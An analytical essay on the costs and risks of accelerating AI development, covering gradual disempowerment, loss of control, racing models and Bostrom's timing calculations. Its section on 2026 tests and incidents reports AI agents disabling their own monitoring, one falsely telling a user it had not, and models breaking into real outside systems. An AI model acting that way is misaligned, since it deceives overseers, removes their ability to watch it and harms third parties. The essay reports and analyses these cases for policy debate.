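In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a bad outcome that involves no machine rebellion and no terrorist building a weapon. They start from the premise that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms depend on workers, and governments depend on taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This dependence gives ordinary people influence even where their formal rights are weak.

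As AI becomes a cheaper substitute for people, their influence over the economy, government and culture shrinks. Workers lose bargaining power when employers can do without them. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens prosperous or content, much as some governments funded by oil neglect theirs. As AI produces more of the culture, people have less influence over the ideas that might have led them to resist. These changes reinforce one another, because wealth buys political influence and politics shapes the economy. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could permanently leave humanity without control of its future.

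Under the definitions advocates generally use, this case fits neither scenario. It is catastrophic, so the risks are not overblown, but it could happen without misuse and without AI systems acting against their developers' wishes.

Winning a race offers little protection, because the winning country might be the first to stop needing its own people. Speed also leaves less time to notice the change and to find new ways of giving people income and a say. But one country holding back alone may not help much either, since competition drives the process. A firm that keeps human staff can lose business to one that doesn't, and states face the same pressure. If rivals go ahead anyway, the main effect of one country's restraint may be that foreign machines displace its workers instead of domestic ones.

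Accelerating could therefore be the better choice if the leader gained enough power to set common rules and then used it to protect people's influence, both at home and abroad. That is a lot to expect from a government that depends less and less on its citizens. A more hopeful possibility is that people with capable, obedient AI assistants could ask them for warnings and good advice. This would help if the problem were ignorance, but a shopkeeper may have to replace her staff even if she understands why.

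Kulveit and colleagues support their case with a mechanism and historical comparisons, but it remains theoretical because nobody has yet measured such a process running its course. It is a reason to be cautious about the two-scenario comparison, but it gives weaker support for any particular speed of AI development.

### When no one can control what wins

The physicist Max Tegmark, quoted by Mateusz, calls the contest for superintelligence "not an arms race but a suicide race". The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but in a suicide race both sides lose massively as soon as either builds superintelligence, because neither can control it.

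Controlling such systems might still be possible but take longer than a race allows. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), by the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, reproduces his colleague Chris Olah's graph of how hard AI safety might be. It ranges from trivial to impossible, with problems like the steam engine and the Apollo programme in between. If safety is like the steam engine, engineers can learn from accidents as they go, and speed may do little damage. But a problem like Apollo needs a long, deliberate effort, so it matters a great deal when such systems arrive. Hubinger thinks most current models are pretty well aligned, meaning that their goals are roughly what their developers intended, but he remains very worried about future ones.

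Suppose researchers need ten years to learn how to control AI, but a race leaves them only three. If a rival will finish in three years whatever anyone else does, accelerating does not prevent the disaster. If holding back would slow the rival or make an agreement possible, accelerating gives up the only chance of survival. Accelerating can add only a few years of earlier benefits before the disaster, which is the smoker's consolation from the previous section.

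One further defence of racing is Aschenbrenner's hope that the leader will use its lead to be cautious. This works only if the lead is long enough for the research and the leader stops racing. In June 2026, Sacks put America's lead at six to nine months, which would not cover a shortfall of seven years.

People who expect AI to be overwhelmingly powerful have particular reason to take this case seriously. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the assumptions that might motivate the United States to race also imply that racing is extremely dangerous, partly because it risks loss of control.

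### What tests and incidents in 2026 revealed

Nobody knows for certain which of these cases is real, but AI companies and their outside reviewers produced some relevant evidence in 2026. Anthropic argued in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment it knew about was unlikely to do great harm, and that severe and pervasive undetected misalignment was very unlikely. It also acknowledged that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grew. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

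METR reviewed the argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and the reviewers were not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was relatively light and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report.

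The finding that Anthropic's models posed a low risk in July 2026 relies on their limited capability, the one protection that accelerating development is certain to remove. If the models had been safe because Anthropic knew how to align them, more powerful successors might have been just as safe. The finding is therefore weak evidence that faster development would keep the risk low.

METR published two further assessments in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found the risk of catastrophe low, but judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The reviewers saw extensive private data for the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most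 informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could speed up other developers, so competition was already making it harder for outsiders to tell the scenarios apart.

AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) have done things their developers did not authorise. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases from October. An agent working on a repair switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. It had treated an earlier instruction not to send messages during a search as permission. Another agent was moving a program to a new system and removed its monitoring to match a reference version, then falsely told the user it had not. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened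 Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that the company did not rate these incidents among its most severe. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's models had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, on their own initiative.

Anthropic disclosed comparable trouble in two reports. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which the testers had deliberately allowed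 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The usual safeguards against hacking were off in all these tests, so nine in 43 is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

These incidents fit more than one scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor could point to familiar causes that engineers know how to fix, such as a misconfigured network and ambiguous instructions. Someone who expects control to be hard would point out that both OpenAI agents considered whether to preserve the monitoring before weakening it. We can learn little about superintelligence from these incidents, but they make it hard to argue that developers have already solved the problem of control.

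Better tests might narrow the range. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that there are currently no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems would try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training has made it trustworthy or only taught it to pass such tests.

### Whether the omissions matter

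| Scenario | Does accelerating still come out ahead? | What that depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI, no decisive advantage | Doubtful for the race version; the exposure and defence versions are unaffected | Whether a temporary lead is worth the added danger of conflict and haste |
| Serious but recoverable harm | Often, at least for useful adoption | Whether the benefits of speed exceed the harm from hasty deployment |
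| Gradual loss of influence | Probably not, though holding back alone may do little good | Whether rivals continue anyway, and whether a winner would protect people's influence |
| Control out of reach on a fast schedule | No; at best it makes no difference | Whether holding back buys time, or a leader would stop before the finish |

An advocate can fairly reply that every decision table omits something. A table can leave out any case that would not change the decision. For example, someone deciding whether to take an umbrella doesn't need a column for hail if she would also take it in hail.

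A case meets that condition if accelerating is also better in it. It may also meet it if accelerating is worse there but the case is too unlikely, or the loss too small, to outweigh the gains elsewhere. Suppose accelerating is better by an amount G in the cases the table includes and worse by an amount L in the case it leaves out, which has probability q. Accelerating remains the better choice overall if

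q < G / (G + L).

With a gain of 5 and a loss of 15, the omission is harmless if the missing case has a probability below 25 per cent. With a loss of 95, the limit is 5 per cent. (These figures are invented, and they assume that the choice doesn't affect q.)

By this standard, the advocate can probably leave out recoverable harm, since accelerating is often the better choice there and any loss is modest. Omitting the scenario in which no one gains a decisive advantage doesn't harm the exposure and defence versions, but it is a serious gap in the race version, because that scenario removes the reward for winning and may leave most of the danger. Gradual disempowerment might not change the decision if one country's restraint made no difference to the outcome.

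Uncontrollable AI is the hardest case to justify leaving out. If holding back would give people enough time to learn control, L includes human survival, and even a small probability of this case could reverse the choice. The advocate's best answer is that holding back would gain no time, because rivals would reach the same point on the same date. L would then be close to zero, and she could justifiably drop the case. But this answer depends on another of the argument's premises, that rivals go equally fast whatever one does. If that premise is false, she has to argue that the uncontrollable case is very improbable, and it is hard to see how she could be confident of that given the current state of the science of measuring control.

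## What speed costs if the risks are overblown

Even if advanced AI poses no catastrophic danger, as the left-hand column of the argument's table assumes, rushing its development can still have serious drawbacks.

### Three meanings of "costless"

An advocate who calls speed costless might mean any of these:

- **No cost at all.** Accelerating uses up nothing of value and leaves nobody worse off.
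- **No net cost.** Accelerating has costs, but its benefits are larger.
- **No irreversible cost.** Whatever goes wrong, people can put it right later.

The argument depends only on the claim that acceleration does no net harm if the risks are overblown, but irreversible harms matter too. Someone who accelerates and later finds she was mistaken can slow down again, provided nothing permanent has happened.

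If AI's benefits are coming anyway, accelerating development by a year gains only one extra year of them. The same applies to harms that are coming anyway. For example, if AI is going to replace a translator in 2032 and acceleration moves the date to 2030, she loses two years of work. Other harms happen only because development is rushed.

The overblown-risk scenario also covers two very different cases. AI might become enormously powerful and prove easy to control, or it might be harmless because it disappoints. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, points out that people who fear AI and people who are thrilled by it would give an investor much the same advice, because both expect it to transform the world. For an investor, the opposite of the fearful view is "it's all a bubble". Speed brings the largest benefits in the first case and wastes the most money in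 the second, so an advocate can't combine the benefits of one with the costs of the other.

### Money already committed

In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) counts more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 per cent from a year earlier. The four companies' forecasts for the whole year total $720 billion to $740 billion.

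Their commitments for later years are even larger. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed to more than $3 trillion of leases and purchases, according to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. Not all of this is for data centres, and the companies count their commitments differently. Alphabet's alone exceed $1 trillion, nearly eight times the figure a year earlier, and some of Meta's leases run for up to 30 years. Free cash flow, the cash left over after investment, has turned negative at both Alphabet and Meta, which are among the most profitable companies in the world.

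Some of these contracts are harder to leave than they look. 凤凰网科技's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal analysis, describes Meta's lease on a huge data centre in Louisiana. The lease runs for four years from 2029 and can be extended to 20, but Meta has promised to cover bondholders' losses if it doesn't stay the full 20 years. The Journal found that nine companies have about $3 trillion of commitments that don't appear on their balance sheets, and these could become a severe burden if demand is lower than expected.

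An index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters attributed November's sell-off to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. The fall suggests that investors had become less sure that there would be enough customers for all the data centres, though a drop in share prices doesn't itself destroy anything useful.

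If demand keeps growing, the companies have mostly bought early what they would have bought anyway. A building or power line finished three years too soon can still be used when the customers arrive. Chips lose value faster because better ones come out within a few years, so a company that buys them well ahead of demand wastes much of the money.

Yglesias adds that the resources now going into AI would not otherwise sit idle. He is answering people who subtract data centre construction from economic growth and conclude that a slowdown in AI would severely damage the economy. His point is reassuring for anyone who wants to slow down, but it also means that speed has an opportunity cost, because electricians and engineers building data centres are not building houses or hospitals.

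### Costs to people outside the industry

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures restricting data centres, by CNBC's count. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) reports the result. Opponents complain about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Where data centres do push up bills, speed is part of the cause, because a company can build one faster than a utility can build power stations and transmission lines. A slower build-out might use as much electricity in the end, but it would give the grid time to expand.

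The evidence on jobs is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found in American payroll records that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by more than a tenth relative to less exposed ones. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in Denmark. Neither study covers the much more capable agents of 2026. Acceleration mainly brings job losses forward, but it probably makes them harsher too, because an occupation can shrink largely through retirement over twenty years, but employers have to dismiss people if it shrinks in three.

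Only some kinds of acceleration weaken rules, since a government can subsidise research without relaxing any. When a government does drop useful safeguards, some of the harm that follows would not otherwise have happened. Proper testing could have protected the patients harmed by the sepsis tool that failed in hospitals, and correcting the tool later doesn't help them. Hurry also causes ordinary failures, such as security patches that disrupt the systems they are supposed to protect.

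Concentration of power is harder to classify, because frontier models are expensive at any speed and a few companies would probably lead the industry anyway. But few organisations can sign contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and a faster race favours those that can. It also gives competitors, courts and legislatures less time to respond before companies become powerful, and that power is difficult to reduce afterwards. A government that sees the leading companies as national champions also has a reason to be lenient with them.

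Acceleration can also raise tension between states, even if AI would give none of them a decisive advantage. A government that wrongly believes its rival is about to gain permanent superiority may still sabotage or attack it. Bostrom (2026) argues mostly for haste in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, yet he accepts that systems just short of AGI could raise the stakes enough to trigger a major war. Such a war would be an irreversible harm caused by the race itself.

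So accelerating has downsides, and some may be permanent. It could still be the better choice, because holding back has downsides too.

### What people lose by waiting

The benefits of AI are easiest to measure in medicine. Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results of a Swedish randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening in *The Lancet*, covering about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, although that difference was not statistically significant. Earlier results showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

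That means screening finds the cancer in about 67 more of every thousand women with breast cancer. A health service that delays adopting such a tool for a year will miss some of these cancers at screening. But the trial is poor evidence for speeding up frontier AI development. It began recruiting in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the years since have gone into enrolling patients and following them up, which a more powerful chatbot would not have made much faster.

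A stronger case for speed has to rest on benefits that only much more advanced AI could bring, such as those discussed in Bostrom's paper.

### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. The condition is ordinary mortality, and about 170,000 people die each day. He takes a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and asks which launch date would give them the longest and best lives.

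His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

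(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Few people think the choice is really now or never, so Bostrom next lets the launch date vary. Each year of delay exposes people to ordinary causes of death but gives safety researchers time to reduce the risk of the launch. His formula for the best date amounts to waiting until the risk has fallen to

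(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5 per cent), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives a threshold of about 19 per cent. Delaying another year for research saves more life than it loses only when the risk is above that threshold.

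These are some of the best waiting times in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
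| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The longest waits make sense when safety progress is moderate. Slow progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and with very fast progress researchers soon finish the safety work.

Some of these answers are very sensitive to further assumptions. With an initial risk of 50 per cent and safety improving by 1 per cent a year, the best choice in the table is to launch at once. If people value each future year 3 per cent less than the year before it, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, launching at once is best again. The best wait then becomes 4.4 years if the calculation also reflects that most people value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth.

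Bostrom's most elaborate models separate the time before AGI exists from a pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after researchers have the real system to study. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and once it arrives, research removes risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months and 25 per cent a year for the following year. With an initial risk of 50 per cent, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once AGI exists. If people could also choose when AGI arrives, the best plan would be to have it immediately and still pause for 1.3 years before deploying it widely.

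If the risks are overblown, the initial risk is zero and the formula always favours launching at once. Bostrom's model therefore strongly supports the left-hand column, provided that superintelligence can abolish ageing. But it does not support choosing speed without knowing how dangerous AI is. If safety improves by 10 per cent a year, the optimal choice under the model is to launch immediately when the estimated initial risk is 5 per cent, but to wait more than nine years when it is 50 per cent.

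### Objections to the model

Bostrom's model overstates the harm of short delays. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is under 0.8 per cent of the world's population. Bostrom uses a rate of 2.5 per cent because he spreads the risk of death evenly over the remaining 40 years, but most people alive today will die decades from now. With the actual rate in his formula and safety improving by 10 per cent a year, the acceptable risk drops from about 19 to about 6 per cent. The acceptable risk would gradually rise, because the death rate of people now alive will increase as they age. Even so, someone facing an initial risk of 20 per cent would wait several years instead of eight months.

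Bostrom also assumes in most of his tables that nothing except superintelligence will do much to extend life. But he writes that it might make sense to launch 50 years from now if people became confident that age-related decline would soon slow by 90 per cent without AGI. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although it could change his answer more than many of the things he models in detail.

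Average life expectancy may also not be the right thing to maximise. On that measure, a policy certain to kill 97 per cent of humanity and give the remaining 3 per cent 1,400 years each would narrowly beat doing nothing. Bostrom doesn't recommend this, and he later adds risk aversion and priority for the worst off, but the example shows how little the 97 per cent figure can justify by itself.

Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's analysis leaves out future generations, whom his earlier work treated as overwhelmingly important. Häggström thinks that most people would refuse a substantial chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life, and that many care about what happens after they die. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He wants a solid majority of the world's population behind such a decision, though not unanimity.

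Bostrom says that he is examining one perspective among several, and that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" and wants him to take responsibility for what he chose to publish first. That seems harsh, since the paper's title states the restriction. The objection about consent is better. It is strongest when the launch might kill people who never agreed to it. If the risks are overblown, the objection is at its weakest, and the sick could reply that nobody asked them to consent to a delay.

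### Barnett's case for acceleration

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, defends acceleration mainly on the grounds that it would bring people alive now faster medical progress, greater prosperity and a wider range of products. He gives little weight to effects millions of years away because he thinks nobody can predict them. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty years, so he doubts anyone can know how the pace of AI will affect the distant future.

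He also rejects the common reply that even a small reduction in the chance of extinction outweighs any benefit to the living because so many people could exist later. An asteroid that wiped out complex life might leave the universe empty, but AI systems that replaced humanity would presumably build a civilisation of their own. Barnett thinks that replacement would be a disaster for the eight billion people it killed but wouldn't destroy all future value. This assumes that the machines' civilisation would be worth having, which many people would dispute, for instance because there might be nobody to enjoy it if the machines weren't conscious.

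That leaves a comparison between the lives AI might end and the lives it might save. Barnett would accept a year's delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay that cut it by one. He estimates that the decade's delay would lose nearly a billion lives, which is high, since 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 620 million over ten years. His two judgements still look right if each death counts equally. A year of deaths is about 0.75 per cent of humanity, so a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. The true threshold is lower, because this calculation assumes AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, and new treatments need trials and factories.

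Barnett doubts that delay would reduce the risk by even that much. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. He thinks AI is following the same path and points to how well-behaved current models usually are. His account of the history is fair, but it supports widespread use more than speed. If society learns from experience with each generation of AI, releasing new generations faster leaves less time to learn from each, and no one would be left to learn from an accident that killed everyone.

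He has a better answer to people who would speed up medical AI and slow down everything else. He argues that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they depended on industries that did not yet exist, such as large-scale production of liquid helium. In his view, agents that can do most kinds of work will help patients more than specialised medical tools, and the same generality makes them risky.

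Barnett accepts that his case depends largely on the risk being low, so he is not making a two-scenario argument. He thinks the risk is probably low, and he says what evidence would change his mind.

### The opposite argument, for slowing down

People who favour caution sometimes reverse the two-scenario argument. They argue that slowing down saves us if the risks are real, and that we lose little if the risks are overblown, because the benefits only arrive a few years later. They conclude that we should slow down either way.

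This argument concedes that slowing down is somewhat worse in the left-hand column, so it isn't a dominance argument. It resembles the case for buying insurance, where a small certain cost protects against a large possible one. Whether insurance is worth buying depends on its price and the chance of needing it. In the earlier invented example, holding back was the right choice once the chance of danger exceeded about 9 per cent. If delay lost 20 points instead of 2 in the harmless case, the chance of danger would have to exceed about 50 per cent for holding back to be the right choice.

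"We lose little" therefore needs the same scrutiny as its counterpart, "speed is costless". If AI disappoints, a delay may do very little harm. If AI is powerful and safe, and could eventually cure most diseases, a delay of several years might mean that tens or even hundreds of millions of people die before they can benefit, even though humanity as a whole would still receive the benefits later.

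A delay could also last longer than anyone intended. Bostrom lists many ways a pause might go wrong. It could become a permanent ban, regulation could slow useful products without reducing the real dangers, and the enforcement system could make governments more authoritarian. He doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are, but a supporter of slowing down who says it would do little harm has to argue that they are improbable.

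She can reply that a few years are trivial compared with the whole human future. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction. But for people now in hospital, the loss from even a short delay is enormous. Whether "we lose little" is true therefore depends partly on how much weight people not yet born should have, which is an ethical question that we can't settle with evidence about AI.

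The other half of the opposite argument has a gap as well, because slowing down saves nobody unless people use the time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes a model of a laboratory that pauses. While it pauses, it takes no new steps in capability and so runs none of the risk that comes with them, but the systems it already has remain dangerous. If their danger is w a month and safety knowledge grows at a rate m, a pause of δ months adds

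w × (1 − e^(−mδ)) / m

of exposure, and the knowledge gained makes later development safer. Suppose, with invented figures, that existing systems carry a 0.1 per cent risk each month and the pause lasts a year. If knowledge grows at 10 per cent a month, the pause adds about 0.7 per cent of exposure, which later safety gains may easily repay. If research achieves nothing, it adds 1.2 per cent and brings no benefit at all.

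### Buterin's two views of the future

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, comes close to making another two-scenario argument, this one against racing for dominance. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) describes two broad schools of thought about AI. One expects a technological revolution on the scale of industrialisation or the internet, in which AI does not yet replace everything people do. Buterin thinks someone who believes this will naturally want all of humanity to share the technology, and will not want it "dominated by a small group of people in one country". The other school thinks superintelligence powerful enough to destroy the world may be less than three years away. Buterin writes that someone who believes this will be appalled that the people who agree are still building it at full speed.

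Buterin criticizes a plan he attributes to Scott Alexander, in which the more safety-minded companies would race to build a lead, pause at the dangerous moment to make their system safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. He thinks this is much the same as the openly nationalist case for racing, because in both cases a group that trusts itself accelerates to get ahead of people it doesn't trust.

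Buterin's objection in the milder future is about who controls AI, so it doesn't imply that anyone should slow down. A country could develop AI quickly and share it widely, and he has some sympathy for Chinese and other labs that publish their models for anyone to use. His objection is therefore compatible with most of the ordinary case for speed, but it does challenge the assumption that keeping a national lead is a benefit in the left-hand column, because a lead may be good for the country that has it but bad for everyone else.

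Like the arguments it opposes, though, the passage leaves out a premise, which is that governments would have good grounds to believe a foreign frontrunner would share. Buterin observes that countries outside Europe learned in the nineteenth century what it meant to face industrialised opponents without being industrialised themselves. A government without those grounds would not feel safe relying on the frontrunner, and could easily take that history as a reason to race.

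## If the risks are real, whether being first protects anyone

People who make the race version of the argument think that if the risks are real, a country or company is safer if it develops advanced AI first. Whether they are right depends on the danger, because being first protects against some dangers much better than others.

### Dangers that winning can and can't prevent

Being first most clearly protects against a hostile state's use of AI. If China would use superintelligence to dominate other countries, the United States would have a good chance of preventing that if it first built a superintelligence it could control. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei arguing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

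Winning helps less if the worry is that a careless rival will lose control of its own system. A safe American superintelligence would not by itself stop a Chinese laboratory from finishing an unsafe one six months later. The winner would have to stop the rival, share its safety techniques, or build defences that could contain whatever escaped. AI safety writers use "pivotal act" to mean a drastic step that permanently changes the situation, such as preventing anyone else from building dangerous AI. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a pseudonymous critique, describes Anthropic's real strategy as a race that ends in a gamble on such an act.

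Winning the race does not protect a state from losing control of its own system. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) accept that a state with a decisive advantage could put itself at the top of a new international hierarchy, but write that the superintelligence might take that place instead if it escaped control.

Katja Grace makes a similar point in her 2023 *Time* essay, "AI Is Not an Arms Race". She compares AI developers to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by walking carefully, but if one person sprints, the ice may break under everyone. Sprinting because a neighbour seems about to sprint doesn't make a person safe, even if he is the faster runner. The comparison favours caution partly because the riches are still there for those who arrive late. If the first person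 ashore could keep the riches from everyone else and enslave them, some sprinting might be reasonable.

### How much extra risk a race can justify

Both considerations fit into a single calculation. Let a win by one's own side, with the AI under control, be worth 1. Let a rival's win, also under control, be worth v, and let loss of control be worth 0 whoever causes it. Let q be the chance of losing control and w the chance of winning, with r standing for racing and s for holding back. Racing is the better choice when

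(1 − q_r)[w_r + (1 − w_r)v] > (1 − q_s)[w_s + (1 − w_s)v].

Each side of the inequality is the chance that the AI stays under control, multiplied by the average value of the two possible winners.

Suppose, with invented figures, that racing raises the chance of winning from 30 to 70 per cent, that holding back carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, and that a rival's win is worth half as much as one's own. If one's own win counts as 1 and loss of control as 0, holding back has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.65, or 0.585. Racing has an expected value of 0.85 times the chance of keeping control, so it is better as long as its own risk of losing control stays below about 31 per cent. If a rival's win is worth 90 per cent as much as one's own, the limit is only about 14 per cent.

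| Value of a rival's win (v) | Highest acceptable risk if racing raises the chance of winning from 30% to 70% | Highest acceptable risk if racing raises it from 30% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 12% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Someone who doesn't mind who wins should accept no added risk from racing. The same is true of someone whose rival would speed up just as much as she does, because racing then doesn't change her chance of winning. A person who thinks a rival's victory would be worse than losing control gives v a negative value. If v is −0.5, racing would be better even if it made loss of control certain, a conclusion few advocates would accept.

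People can reasonably disagree about v, partly because it depends on whose interests count. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish a case for racing based on national self-interest from a moral one. An American official who cares only about American security may put v close to zero. The moral case is more demanding because it requires an American victory to be much better for the whole world. A Brazilian might fear domination by either superpower and see little difference between them.

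### Why competitors cut corners

The calculation takes the risk from racing as given, but there are several formal models meant to explain it. The best known is in *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which first appeared in 2013. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets its capability by luck and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's speed is its capability minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. Here e measures enmity between the teams, and 1 − e is the same as v.

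Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leading team is ahead of the second by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, which would give it an expected score of slightly less than s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, its expected score is (1 − e)s, so it will stay behind as long as s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than that.

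With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. With the same lead and enmity of 0.1, it can take every precaution. So the model supports the view that careful developers should be far ahead. But the more a team fears a rival's victory, the more risk it will accept and the more risk the competition produces. When v is 0.5, the earlier figures justified racing up to a risk of 31 per cent, but a leader with a lead of only 0.2 would run about twice that risk.

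Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous because it narrows the gap between the top two. If each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random from a fixed range, that gap averages a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that teams take more risks when they know more about their own and each other's capabilities.

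*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a later model with a similar trade-off between safety and performance. It compares races in which capabilities are unknown, private or public, and considers how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. In a very decisive race, a team gains more from each precaution it drops, which is a reason to expect teams to take fewer.

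In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to be disastrous when it does. They also find that a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, firms still race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

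This behaviour is rational. Suppose, using invented figures, that AGI has a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster in which every firm loses 100, and that otherwise the winner gains 50 and the other firms gain nothing. On average, winning is then worth −10 and losing is worth −40. Each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but would still rather build it than let a competitor do so.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that it can help in some circumstances to consolidate the industry, limit resources, give firms ways to commit themselves, or have a cautious public project enter the race. Consolidation is an awkward remedy for people like Sacks, who objected to letting the leading companies form a cartel. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

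All these models assume that a developer must give up speed to gain safety. That is plausible for a long pause to run tests, but less so for safety work that also makes a product more reliable, which customers will pay for. The models are useful for working out what follows from the trade-off, but not for estimating how much speed a real company would lose for a given gain in safety.

### War and power at home

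A race between states brings dangers that don't depend on AI escaping control. Katzke and Futerman argue that one of them follows from the assumptions of the race version itself. A lead in superintelligence would be militarily decisive only if capabilities jumped too quickly for other states to keep up and the technology could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. But a government that expected its deterrent to become useless would see the project as a threat to its survival, and might attack before it was finished.

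On their analysis, a state can avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways. Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, but the case for racing assumes that governments are well informed. It might keep the project secret, which is probably impossible at the scale required. Or its rivals might believe they can win, but that implies a race too close for anyone to be confident of winning.

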